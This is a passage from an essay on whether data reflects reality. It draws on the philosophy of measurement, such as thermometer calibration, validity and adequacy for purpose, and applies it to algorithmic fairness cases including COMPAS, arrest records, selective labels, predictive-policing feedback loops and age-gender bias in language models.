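The strong form would also discredit the data that critics of algorithms rely on, such as the court records ProPublica used and the images Birhane counted. If human design were enough to discredit a dataset, nobody could say that a thermometer in the shade measures air temperature better than one on a sunny wall.

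A more modest form of the argument, which avoids these problems, is that a particular way of making data can distort what a particular use of it depends on. To show this, a critic has to identify a step in making the record and explain how it changes the answer to the user's question.

A false entry on a death certificate can be harmless for one use and misleading for another. If a doctor records a suicide as a stroke, the total number of deaths is still correct, so an actuary can still calculate life expectancy accurately, but a researcher studying suicide will count too few cases. Suppose 100 people in a district kill themselves each year, and doctors record only 60 of the deaths as suicides because families will see the certificates. The annual count is 40% too low, but if doctors always hide the same share, it still shows correctly whether suicide is rising. If the government then moves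 the cause of death to an anonymous form and doctors begin to record 90, recorded suicides rise by half even though the true number has not changed.

The modest form also fits a case that Crawford describes in Microsoft's *Exploring the Biases of Big Data*. Researchers studied tweets about floods in Queensland, Australia. Most came from people in cities, and they obscured the experiences of those most directly affected, some of whom had lost power and telephone connections. The floods helped to remove their victims from the data, so the tweets were misleading in a predictable direction about who needed help. They might have been adequate for studying how people in cities talk about floods.

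This kind of argument has to be made separately for each dataset and each use. It gives no reason to distrust the thermometer, and the flood tweets are not evidence against hospital records.

### Who has to show that the data is sound

Scholars who say that raw data does not exist can fairly reply that few of them hold the strong form of that claim. A review published by the LSE (2013) took the title of Gitelman's collection to state its main argument, but Gitelman and Jackson had written that they wanted the title to work as "a friendly reminder and a prompt" rather than a thesis. They also deny that criticising objectivity is meant to show that it is bad or mythical. boyd and Crawford do not think that all interpretations are equally good.

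On this reading, the slogan is a claim to authority. IBM advertised in 2009 and 2010 that its data was "actually telling us where the world is going". Someone who says this is asking for trust before explaining how people produced the data. Critics reply that the explanation should come first, and that whoever wants others to rely on the records bears the burden of proof.

The burden should fall there for a practical reason. The modest argument requires a critic to find the step that causes the distortion, but often only the organisation that holds the records can look for it. boyd and Crawford point out that social media companies decide who may use their data, and that outsiders can neither reproduce nor evaluate the findings of researchers who have access. Those researchers may avoid awkward questions for fear of losing that access. If data counted as sound until proved otherwise, a company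 could protect a bad dataset by keeping it secret.

However, a critic who shows that a company has not defended its data has given people a reason to withhold trust, not proved that the data is wrong. The burden of defending data must also be one that somebody could meet, or the argument is no different from the strong form. A weather service can meet it by publishing where its thermometers are and how often it checks them against a reference instrument. A company that will not disclose how it collected and cleaned its records has not met it, even if the records are accurate.

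## The case that objectivity depends on how well a measurement is validated

Many philosophers of measurement think that numbers can be objective, but that the evidence for this has to come from the process that produced them rather than from the dataset itself. A weather service, for example, gives outsiders a reason to trust its figures by publishing where its thermometers stand and how often it checks them. How many readings it has collected has little to do with that reason. Other relevant evidence includes how much sunlight disturbs the thermometers and whether different kinds of instruments agree with them.

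### What a temperature reading means

Temperature is a good test case because hardly anybody doubts that thermometers work, although nobody can see a temperature. Eran Tal points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* that the main theories of measurement are mostly compatible because they deal with different aspects of measuring.

On the *representational theory*, to measure is to assign numbers so that relations between the numbers match relations that people can observe between things. If one rod sticks out beyond another when they lie side by side, it gets the larger number, and two rods laid end to end get the sum. Temperatures do not add up like this. Two buckets of water at 30°C make a bigger bucket at 30°C when someone pours them together, not one at 60°C. In 1946 the psychophysicist S. S. Stevens sorted scales by how much of the arithmetic carries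 over:

| Scale | What the numbers preserve | Example | Changes that lose no information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Which class a thing belongs to | Codes for male and female | Swapping one code for another |
| Ordinal | Order | Hardness of minerals, from 1 to 10 | Any relabelling that keeps the order |
| Interval | Order and the size of differences | Degrees Celsius | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant, as in converting to Fahrenheit |
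| Ratio | Order, differences and ratios | Kelvins, kilograms | Multiplying by a positive number |

Water at 60°C is not twice as hot as water at 30°C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. On the Kelvin scale the two temperatures are about 333 and 303, so the first is about 10% higher than the second.

Deng and Varzi (2019), in *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness*, point out that mistakes of this kind are easy to make with the data that models learn from. Restaurant reviews rank meals, but they do not show how much better four stars is than three. Suppose restaurant A has one review of 1 star and one of 5, while restaurant B has a 3 and a 4. B has the higher average, 3.5 against 3. If the website had called its top grade 10 instead of 5, the order of the grades would be the same, but A would have the higher average, 5.5 against 3.5. Similarly, a court cannot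 assume that a defendant with a COMPAS score of eight is twice as likely to reoffend as one with a score of four.

The representational theory explains what the numbers on a scale can mean, but not how an instrument produces errors. *Operationalism* avoids that problem by defining a quantity as whatever a procedure yields. The physicist Percy Bridgman wrote in 1927 that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". On this view, temperature measured with a mercury column and temperature measured with an electrical sensor are strictly two quantities, though Bridgman allowed one name for both as long as the results agreed within experimental error.

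Defining a quantity by the procedure that measures it makes it clear what a number refers to, but it also means the procedure can never be wrong about that quantity. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) quotes the COMPAS documentation, which defines recidivism as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". Arrest records are an excellent measure of recidivism in that sense, but a judge who wants to know about crimes rather than arrests would need a different number.

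Realists hold that the air has a temperature whether or not anyone measures it. This view fits how scientists talk about error, and it explains why thermometers that work on different principles tend to agree, since they all respond to the same temperature. It is less useful for working out how large an error is, because nobody can look up the true value, and several instruments might agree only because they share a bias.

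Since the early 2000s, Tal and others have developed a *model-based account* of measurement by studying how laboratories maintain standards such as the second and the kilogram. They distinguish the physical process, in which an instrument interacts with an object and its surroundings, from the measurement model, a set of assumptions about that process. A thermometer on a sunny wall absorbs heat from the wall as well as from the air, so a good model of it includes the wall.

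On this account, results must fit what is already known about the quantity and be consistent across different instruments, environments and models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article calls this consistency "objectivity". If a result stays the same when the instrument changes, people can reasonably attribute it to the object rather than the instrument. For a risk score, changing the instrument would mean using a different kind of evidence about offending, not training another model on the same records.

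### How to check a thermometer without knowing the temperature

Suppose an early experimenter marks a glass tube at 0 in melting ice and at 100 in boiling water, then divides the space between into 100 equal parts. The marks are right only if the liquid expands evenly as it warms. To check this, the experimenter would have to compare the height of the liquid with the true temperature at several points, which requires a thermometer already known to be accurate. If a second tube with a different liquid stands at 44 in a warm bath while the first stands at 50, at least one of the liquids expands unevenly, but the experimenter cannot tell which from the readings. The physicist Ernst Mach concluded that there is no fact of the matter until people agree on a standard liquid.

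Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, accepts that the reasoning is circular but denies that this invalidates it. He argues that nobody needs a starting point free of assumptions, because people begin with a rough method, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first.

Touch puts ice, bathwater and a boiling kettle in the right order of temperature. If a thermoscope, a device that shows which of two things is hotter but gives no number, agreed with touch in such clear cases, people could trust it. They could then rely on it over touch in doubtful cases, as when lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has been in snow and cool to one that has been in a hot bath. Thermometers with numbered scales improved on thermoscopes. Their steadier readings let physicists test theories of heat more precisely, and those theories helped them build better thermometers.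 Chang calls each round of improvement an "epistemic iteration".

The process could still go wrong if every round relied on the same assumption. A mercury thermometer works because mercury expands when it warms, so it seems circular to use one to test whether objects expand when heated. Researchers can avoid this by first checking the thermometer against an instrument that does not depend on expansion, such as a constant-volume gas thermometer. Developers could retrain a risk tool on new arrest records every year for decades without making such a check. A survey in which people report their own offences would come closer to an independent check, although it would have its own errors.

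### Indication and outcome

An instrument's *indication* may be the digits on a display or the marks on a questionnaire. The *outcome* that someone infers from it usually has a unit and a margin of uncertainty. For example, the outcome of weighing a stone might be that its mass is 20 ± 1 grams with a probability of 68%.

Inferring the true value from an instrument's reading takes assumptions. Suppose a surveyor's steel tape is correct at 20°C and reads exactly 30 metres on a day when it is 35°C. Steel lengthens by about 12 millionths of its length for each degree, so the tape has stretched by 30 × 0.000012 × 15 = 0.0054 metres, and the true distance is about 5 millimetres more than the reading. At 20°C, the true distance for the same reading would have been 30 metres.

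*Calibration* establishes which outcomes go with which indications, usually by comparison with a standard. Standards are imperfect too, and Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, gives the example of atomic clocks. The second is defined as 9,192,631,770 periods of the radiation from a caesium atom undisturbed by fields, heat or neighbouring atoms. No laboratory can provide such an atom, and the dozen or more clocks that serve as the world's best standards tick at slightly different rates. Physicists estimate how far each clock departs from the definition, for instance by varying the density of the atoms and working out what the rate would be at zero density. When they calibrate an ordinary clock against one of these standards, they allow for the standard's errors instead of reproducing them in the ordinary clock.

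Machine learning developers usually score a model by how often it reproduces the labels, which Tal calls the label-matching conception of accuracy. In 1995 Rich Caruana, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was on a team that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could decide whom to admit to hospital. His neural network scored 0.86 on a measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But another program, trained on the same data, learned the rule that asthma *lowers* a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The rule was true of the records because doctors had often sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment had saved many of them.

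Suppose 20% of patients with asthma would die with ordinary care, but they receive intensive care and only 5% die, compared with 10% of other patients. A model that gives 5% for patients with asthma matches the recorded deaths exactly. But a hospital that took the 5% to mean they were in little danger would send home the people most likely to die there. The doctors wanted to know how likely each patient would be to die if everyone received the same care, which the records could not directly show. The 5% is an indication, or instrument reading, and it does not support the measurement outcome "this patient is at low risk", which is a claim about the patient.

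A defender of the model could reply that it was meant to fit the associations in the world and did so. That would be enough for some purposes. A manager forecasting next winter's deaths under current practice, for example, could use the 5% as it stands. Tal argues that even perfect records would not be enough for deciding whom to admit, because that question is about a situation that never occurred. Doctors could create the missing data only by withholding treatment from people with asthma, which would be unethical, so analysts have to infer the answer using assumptions.

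The comparison with clocks may make this sound easier than it is. Nobody has a theory of how intensive care affects survival that is as precise as physicists' theory of how crowding affects a caesium atom. Still, the team found the problem by talking to doctors, who knew how the hospital had produced its records.

### Data that is good enough for a purpose

If every record may contain some error, people need a way to decide which errors matter. Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, propose asking whether the data is adequate for a particular purpose. They reject the idea that data mirrors the world, because it leaves no room for data to mislead. They also reject the opposite idea, that scientists can freely choose what their data contains.

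The main example is a rain gauge. A meteorologist finds 35 millimetres of water in it, but wind has blown some of the rain past the opening, so more than that fell. She corrects for wind and arrives at 41 millimetres, which could be slightly too high. The uncorrected figure is wrong, yet it is good enough to establish that more than 10 millimetres fell, and the corrected figure is good enough to establish that less than 100 did. A colleague who already knows the true rainfall could use the shortfall in the gauge to estimate the wind speed.

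Whether a measurement is adequate also depends on what other information the user has. Suppose a year of readings adds up to a total that is 8% too low. This is good enough for someone who needs the annual rainfall to within 10%, but not for someone who needs it to within 5%. The second person can still use the readings if she also has wind speed records and a reliable equation for the loss.

A large measurement error can be harmless for some purposes. A geologist who wants to know whether an asteroid killed the dinosaurs can compare the date of the impact with the date of the extinction. A dating method that puts both events too early by the same several million years will still show whether they coincided. Similarly, a risk tool trained on arrests might be adequate for forecasting how many people a jail will book next year, but inadequate for deciding which defendant is more dangerous.

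Researchers can test for the errors that matter to their purpose. To find out how unusual recent warmth is, Shaun Marcott and colleagues reconstructed global temperature over the last 11,300 years from records at 73 sites. Their method smoothed out short warm spells, which would make the present look more exceptional than it is. They measured how much it missed by running it on artificial data with known short-term swings. After allowing for this, they concluded that recent temperatures were higher than during about 72% of the period, down from 82% before the correction.

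### Why corrected fossil data can be better than raw data

In *Using Models to Correct Data*, Bokulich distinguishes the purity of data, or how little anyone has processed it, from its fidelity, or how well it represents what the user wants to know about. People often suspect that adjusted data has been tampered with, and Bokulich argues that this suspicion confuses the two.

Palaeontologists want to know how many kinds of organism lived at different times. The simplest method is to count the kinds found in rocks of each age, but soft bodies rarely fossilise, some ages have left much more rock than others, and collectors have searched Europe and North America more thoroughly than elsewhere. The count of insect kinds from the Cretaceous, the last period of the dinosaurs, was once essentially zero because nobody had found a site from that time with the right conditions to preserve them.

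One way to correct the count uses evolutionary trees. Suppose group B appears in three successive layers of rock and group A only in the top one. The raw count is one, one, two, so diversity seems to have doubled. But if their anatomy shows that A and B are sister groups, which split from a common ancestor, A's line must be as old as B's. The corrected count is two, two, two. Palaeontologists call the missing part of A's line a "ghost lineage". For example, people thought the coelacanth, a fish, had died out in the Cretaceous until someone caught one off South Africa. Its ancestors must have been alive throughout a gap of some 80 million years from which there are no known coelacanth fossils.

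Nobody can go back to count the animals, but researchers can test the correction on a history of life simulated on a computer. They delete parts of the history in the way that real rocks lose fossils, apply the correction and compare the result with the original. Lane and colleagues did this in 2005 and found that the tree-based correction was more accurate than the raw count in most of their scenarios. They also found that it can wrongly show a gradual decline in diversity before a sudden mass extinction, because it extends lineages backwards but seldom forwards.

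The success of a correction in a simulation depends on how realistic the simulation is. Bokulich adds that corrections tend to work best when scientists understand the size of each bias and have independent evidence for the adjustment. In 1972 the palaeontologist David Raup showed that quite different histories, combined with different biases, could produce the same fossil record. The rearrest rates of 40% and 20% raise the same problem, because several combinations of offending and policing would produce them. For fossils, anatomy helps rule out some of the possibilities. Without comparable evidence about how many offenders the police catch in each group, a correction to arrest figures is only another assumption.

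### Data users who did not produce the data

The meteorologist with the rain gauge knows what she wants to find out and how the gauge works. Many people who use data know what they want to find out but not how the data was measured, and those who collected it may not know what it will be used for. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues that this separation can prevent adequacy for purpose from being a good way to evaluate data. Wallis's example comes from research on microbiomes, the communities of microbes that live in places such as the human gut.

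Adrian Currie makes a related point about fossils in *Data, Text & Simulation*, his blog post with Turner. The technician who chips rock away from a rare skull cannot prepare it for just one research question, because others will later use it for questions nobody has thought of yet, and a museum may want to display it. Currie suggests that technicians should balance the uses they expect with those they cannot foresee.

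The objection seems right about the people who produce data, who can't be blamed for failing to meet a standard that nobody had set. It is less convincing about the people who use the data. A developer who trains a risk tool on old court records has a purpose for them, and can at least try to find out how the clerks made them. If that is no longer possible, it becomes hard to judge whether the records are adequate for that purpose, which is a reason for the developer to make a weaker claim.

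### Constructs that no instrument can read directly

Psychologists have no reference instrument for intelligence or anxiety, as a gas thermometer is for temperature, so they had to find other ways to check their tests. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave the classic account of construct validity. Researchers work out what else should be true if a test measures the construct, then check whether it is. For instance, if a questionnaire measures anxiety, people's scores should rise before an exam and agree fairly well with other tests of anxiety.

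A good statistical fit is not enough. In the Rasch model, a common tool for designing tests, the chance p that a person answers a question correctly depends on the person's ability θ and the question's difficulty b:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = θ − b

Someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and someone one unit above it has a 73% chance. If the answers to an English comprehension test follow this pattern, the test will rank people consistently. But the pattern might equally appear if the questions mainly measured reading speed.

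Some philosophers want a stricter standard. Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the results. Anna Alexandrova accepts construct validation in principle, but complains that happiness researchers often skip the theorising it requires. Bradburn, Cartwright and Fuller (2016) propose a three-stage theory of measurement for the social sciences and medicine.

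Jacobs and Wallach brought these ideas into the debate about fair algorithms, beginning with the simple case of height. If h is a person's true height, the nth measurement is

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

where εₙ is the error in that measurement. If the errors are random, with an average of zero, they cancel out as the measurements accumulate. Four readings of 170.4, 169.7, 170.2 and 169.7 centimetres have an average of 170.0.

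Errors are not always random. Research on dating websites found that both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. Suppose men add 2 centimetres on average and women add 1. An analyst who treats the errors as random will overestimate the height gap between the sexes by 1 centimetre, however many profiles the data includes. The equation is still usable if someone measures users' actual heights, finds the average exaggeration for each sex and subtracts it.

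Socioeconomic status is harder to measure, because it covers a person's whole social and economic position. Suppose an analyst uses income in its place. Let s be status, i true income and î recorded income. Treating the record as the person's status takes two assumptions:

s = i, and î = i, so s = î

The equation s = i, which sets status equal to income, is the measurement model, and it could easily be different. If i = 4s², a person whose income quadruples from 400 to 1,600 only doubles in status, from 10 to 20. No formula based on income alone can be right for everybody, because an artist, for example, can have a fortune and a low income.

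The assumption that measured income equals actual income (î = i) can fail too. The British benefits system Universal Credit counted the wages a claimant received in a one-month window. Someone with a monthly wage of £1,000 who was paid on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result, even though each payment was recorded correctly.

Before asking whether a measure is valid, researchers usually check that it is reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when what it measures has not changed. A New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a model of teacher effectiveness. His teaching is unlikely to have improved that much.

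Reliability does not guarantee validity, as a consistently wrong bathroom scale shows. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven kinds of evidence for validity. The tests below apply them to income as a measure of socioeconomic status:

| Kind of validity | What it requires | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Face | The results look plausible | See whether a chief executive scores higher than a barista |
| Content | The measure covers all of the construct and nothing else | List what makes up status, and note that income omits wealth and education |
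| Convergent | The results agree with an established measure | Compare them with a broader index that includes wealth, education and occupation |
| Discriminant | The measure does not pick up something else | Check that scores are not perfectly correlated with gender |
| Predictive | The results predict related things that the measure leaves out | See whether they predict what people buy |
| Hypothesis | The results support what is known about the construct | See whether people with lower scores have worse health |
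| Consequential | Using the results does not undermine values that people want to uphold | Find out who loses benefits because of a score |

Predictive validity in this sense differs from success on held-out cases because it concerns things the measure leaves out. Researchers found a problem with US health-care software this way, by comparing patients' predicted costs with their actual health.

Convergent validity can mislead if the established measure has the same weakness as the new one, as when someone compares COMPAS scores with those of another tool based on arrests. Even when the older measure is sound, people will doubt a new measure that disagrees with it and have no need for one that agrees with it perfectly.

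### Whether consequences and assumptions count against objectivity

The psychologist Samuel Messick argued that the consequences of using a test are part of its validity. Consequences can certainly be evidence of error, as when claimants lost money though they had not earned any more, which revealed a mistake in the measurement of income. But a harmful result does not always mean that the measurement is false. If a builder sets a kitchen counter by the standing height of someone who uses a wheelchair, the figure may be correct to the millimetre and the counter will still be out of reach. In Bokulich and Parker's terms, the figure is accurate but inadequate for the purpose. On Borsboom's definition, the consequences would not affect validity at all. It seems clearer to treat truth and fitness for a particular use as separate questions, since a measure can be true and still unfit for that use.

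Jacobs and Wallach also object to the COMPAS documentation calling the tool "an objective method of estimating the likelihood of reoffending", arguing that measurement modelling always involves assumptions and is "thus never objective". If that were right, a measurement made with the surveyor's tape would not be objective either, because it depends on an assumption about how steel expands. The model-based account gives a better standard. Assumptions are unavoidable, but people can state and test them, as Jacobs and Wallach themselves recommend, and some survive testing better than others.

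Their complaint about COMPAS requires only the weaker claim that calling the method objective is not evidence that arrests are a reasonable stand-in for crimes.

Jacobs and Wallach wrote in 2021 that measurement modelling was still largely missing from computer science. Two years later, Tal looked at several recent medical applications and found that the researchers had consistently counted a model as fully accurate if it matched all the labels, so they could describe a model as both accurate and biased. Doctors, who learn these words from blood tests, would expect a biased test to be inaccurate.

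## Do the records match the population they are taken from?

The first premise of the "data reflects reality" defence is that the records a model learns from correspond to the facts. Researchers can check this wherever somebody has counted the same thing in another way. Age is a good place to start, because people agree on what it means and official statistics give the ages of working women and men.

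### The ages of women and men online

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) compared those statistics with nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. The largest set was 657,035 pictures from Google Images, found by searching for 3,495 occupations and social roles, such as "doctor" and "neighbour". Three people judged the gender and age group of each face. In searches that did not mention gender, the women were on average 0.37 of an age group younger than the men. This is hard to convert into years because the groups differ in width (one runs from 18 to 24 and another from 35 to 54), and averaging their ranks treats them as equally spaced.

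Researchers can work out a celebrity's exact age in a photograph from the date of birth and the date of the picture. Women were on average 6.5 years younger than men in about 450,000 images from the film site IMDb, 5.35 years younger in about 150,000 images from Google and 3.27 years younger in about 58,000 from Wikipedia. These ages are correct, and famous actresses may well be younger than famous actors, but a program that used IMDb to learn the ages of working women in general would still get them wrong.

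Guilbeault and colleagues found no clear age difference between women and men in the US workforce from 2009 onwards, and occupations with more women did not have a younger median age in any year from 2011 to 2023. The researchers could not check the pictures one occupation at a time, because no official figures give age by gender for each occupation. Instead they matched 867 occupations to five broad industries. The ages in the pictures correlated only weakly with the official ones (0.13). In sales, service work and production, women were older than men in every year they examined (2019 to 2023), but in the pictures the men were older. This is good evidence that the pictures are wrong about whole industries, but it doesn't measure how wrong they are about individual occupations such as nurses or lawyers.

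Text has a similar pattern. In GPT-2 Large, a 2019 language model that outsiders can inspect, occupations and roles more strongly associated with men were also more strongly associated with older age, with a correlation of 0.87. The age associations did help to predict the official ages, so they were partly accurate.

In June 2024 the researchers tested GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model now several generations old. They asked it to write 20 résumés for each combination of 54 occupations and 32 names, or 34,560 in all. Half the names were female and half male, and the two sets were similar in popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. On average, the model made applicants with female names 1.6 years younger than those with male names, and gave them 0.9 fewer years of experience and graduation dates 1.3 years more recent.

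The model then scored the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and each year of age added 0.04 points more for men than for women, or about 1.2 points more over 30 years. Young women, however, scored higher than young men.

The applicants were invented, so no single résumé could be right or wrong about its applicant's age. Together, though, the résumés show an age gap that the US workforce does not have. The experiment can't show whether the gap came from the model's training text or from a later stage of training. An employer using the model would want its output to match the workforce, though a defender could still argue that it accurately reflects the web.

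### Arrests and offences

Nobody can take a census of crime, so the records depend much more on who does the recording. Imagine two districts, each with 10,000 people and 500 offenders. Police catch 40% of the offenders in the first and 20% in the second, perhaps because they patrol the first more heavily. If they never arrest an innocent person, or the same offender twice, the records will show 200 arrests in the first district and 100 in the second.

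A model that predicts arrests perfectly will estimate a 2% risk of arrest for residents of the first district and 1% for the second. If policing stays the same, next year's arrests will match both figures. But 5% of people offend in each district, so anyone who reads the estimates as risks of offending will see a twofold difference that does not exist. Yeom and Tschantz call this disparity amplification, which means that the gap between groups is larger in a model's output than in the construct. Here the gap is one percentage point in the output and zero in offending.

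Records can also hide a real difference. If the first district had only 250 offenders, the same catch rates would produce 100 arrests in each district, even though offending would be twice as common in the second.

Police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, seem to resemble the two equal districts. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared the records for 2010 with an estimate of where drug users lived. They based the estimate on a national health survey about drug use and a simulated population matching the city's demographics. Police had recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. The estimated drug users were spread much more evenly, mostly in line with population density.

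Lum and Isaac then ran a published algorithm from PredPol, a company that sold crime-prediction software to police forces. It assumes that crimes cluster in time and place as earthquakes and their aftershocks do. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give its formula for the crime rate in area r at time t:

λᵣ(t) = μᵣ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μᵣ is a background rate, and the sum adds a term for each earlier incident, which happened at time tᵢ. θ controls how much each incident adds, and ω controls how quickly its effect fades. Only recorded incidents enter the sum, so an unrecorded crime cannot affect the prediction.

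Lum and Isaac wrote that the algorithm was "predicting future policing, not future crime". For each day of 2011, they identified the parts of the city it would have flagged for extra patrols. Black residents were about twice as likely as white residents to live in those areas, although estimated drug use was roughly equal in the two groups.

Critics objected that people do not always take drugs at home, so a map of where users live is a poor map of drug crime. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, on the website of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), Lum replies that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession rather than dealing, and that most drug use seems to happen indoors. This reply does not account for the dealing incidents. The estimate also relied on national survey data, so it would miss a neighbourhood where drug use was unusually common for its demographic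 make-up. It is strong enough to cast doubt on a 200-fold difference, but not to establish the true difference.

The study was also a simulation. Lum and Isaac chose drug crime because they could check it against a health survey, but PredPol did not make predictions about drug crime. The Markup (2021) reports that the company's founders later did their own research with Los Angeles data, and said that the arrest rate for people of colour was about the same whether the software or human analysts chose where to patrol. That is a fair defence of the software compared with the analysts, but it doesn't show that the records match the crime, since analysts often work from the same records.

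COMPAS, the risk score at the centre of the Broward County dispute, relies on arrests too, but its maker, Northpointe, has described the label in different ways. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that a 2009 Northpointe study defined reoffending as "a finger-printable arrest involving a charge and a filing". The company's guide for practitioners says the score predicts "a new misdemeanor or felony offense within two years". Only the second definition covers offences that nobody detects. The records also contained clerical errors. ProPublica matched scores to court records by name and date of birth, and found mistakes in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases.

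### When arrest records understate offending by Black Americans

For some violent crimes, arrest records seem to understate offending by Black people, the opposite of the pattern in Oakland. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined nearly 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white. The records include crimes that did not lead to an arrest, so the researchers could calculate what share led to one.

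| Offence | Incidents | Arrested, white offenders | Arrested, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 9,181 | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% |

Much of the gap comes from differences between places. In Memphis, Tennessee, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54% led to an arrest and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates.

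For example, suppose each city has 10,000 assaults, and police arrest 26% of offenders in Memphis and 54% in Nashville, whatever their race. Memphis police would arrest 2,314 of 8,900 Black offenders and 286 of 1,100 white offenders. Nashville police would arrest 3,078 of 5,700 Black offenders and 2,322 of 4,300 white offenders. Together, the two cities would arrest 37% of Black offenders and 48% of white offenders, a gap of 11 points, even though neither city treats the two groups differently.

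Some racial differences in arrest remained within individual police forces. Fogliato and colleagues tried to account for the circumstances of each crime, such as whether the offender had a weapon or knew the victim. The remaining association between race and arrest was small for assaults and larger for robberies. Its size and even its direction depended on which incidents they analysed, so they drew no conclusion about the effect of race itself. Arrest rates were lower in places with more Black offenders. They suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them.

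A risk tool trained on rearrests across Tennessee would tend to underestimate violent reoffending by the kinds of people who are more common in Memphis than elsewhere in the state. It could also underestimate the risk from sex offenders, because so few rapes lead to an arrest. A developer who assumed that arrests exaggerate Black offending, and lowered Black defendants' scores to compensate, might make the first error worse.

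Some evidence also supports the defence. In a US survey that asks people about crimes against them, the racial make-up of violent offenders roughly matches that of people arrested for violent crimes. The premise needs this kind of independent check, and by this measure the records are fairly accurate nationally. But national figures can be accurate even if local ones aren't, and the same records would be misleading for comparing a defendant from Memphis with one from Nashville.

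For drug and traffic offences, by contrast, Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest. The general COMPAS score does not separate these offences from assaults, so its errors may run in both directions.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

As in the bail study, courts see how defendants behave before trial only if judges release them, just as employers and lenders see outcomes only for the people they hire or approve. Researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*. In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), the recorded outcome is

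Y = D × Y*

where Y* is 1 if a defendant would commit a crime when released, and D is 1 if the judge releases him. A recorded 0 can therefore mean either that he behaved well or that he was in jail.

Suppose 100 defendants look identical on paper, but the judge can also see which of them have a relative in court offering a place to stay. She releases 60, and six of them commit a crime. Of the 40 she jails, 20 would have committed one if released. The rate for all 100 is therefore 26%, but a model trained only on the released defendants will estimate 10%. If the court then releases all 100 because the model rates them as low risk, 26 will offend instead of the expected ten.

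Testing the model on other released defendants would not reveal the error. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that such a test measures error only among people whose outcomes are on record. The records alone show only that between six and 46 of the 100 would offend if released, because they don't show how many of the 40 in jail would have.

It takes assumptions to narrow that range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact results if two conditions hold:

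1. Among people with the same recorded details, the decision to release them is unrelated to how they would behave.
2. People with every combination of recorded details have some chance of release.

The judge in the example breaks the first condition because she uses information that is not in the records. The second condition can fail even when the records contain everything she saw. If judges always jail one kind of defendant, more records won't show how such defendants behave when free. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) warn in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard statistical corrections often fail for selective labels, even without hidden information. They propose using cases in which experts decide consistently. This gives a model something to learn from, but it relies on the experts being right, which is often what people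 want to test.

### When predictions affect the next records

Once police act on a model's predictions, the predictions help determine what the next records contain. Lum and Isaac simulated this by assuming that officers would find 20% more crime wherever PredPol's algorithm sent them. When they added those extra crimes to the algorithm's data each day, the gap between the predicted crime rates in the flagged areas and those elsewhere kept growing.

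Ensign and colleagues explain how this can happen using an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two districts, A and B, and the process repeats every day:

1. The urn holds red balls for A and black balls for B, in proportion to the crimes recorded so far.
2. Someone draws a ball at random, notes its colour and puts it back. The officer patrols the district of that colour.
3. If the officer discovers a crime there, one more ball of the same colour goes into the urn. Otherwise nothing changes.

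The share of red balls is the current estimate of A's share of crime. The model assumes that the chance of discovering a crime on a visit equals the district's true crime rate, which is a favourable assumption about the police.

Even if the two districts have equal crime rates, the share of red balls can settle anywhere, rather than at the 50% that would match those rates. The final share follows a beta distribution, a probability curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. If it held one of each, every final share is equally likely. When chance sends the officer to one district more often early on, the crimes found there make later visits to that district more likely.

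If the rates differ even slightly, the long-run result is more extreme. Suppose a visit to A has a 10% chance of turning up a crime and a visit to B an 11% chance. With n_A red and n_B black balls in the urn, the chance that the next ball added is red is

0.10 n_A ÷ (0.10 n_A + 0.11 n_B)

When the urn holds 50 balls of each colour, the chance that the next ball added is red is 47.6%, which is A's true share of the crime. As balls are added at that rate, red falls below half of the urn. When red makes up 40% of the balls, the chance drops to 37.7%. The chance of adding a red ball is always lower than the current red share, so that share shrinks towards zero and the officer ends up going only to B. In simulations with two Oakland districts, the estimated drug-use rates justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the busier one, but the share the urn assigned to it approached 100%.

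Residents' own reports of crime reduce the problem a great deal, because they arrive from both districts whether or not an officer is there. If reports and discoveries count equally, the equations of Ensign and colleagues imply that A's share x settles where

x = 0.10(1 + x) ÷ [0.10(1 + x) + 0.11(2 − x)]

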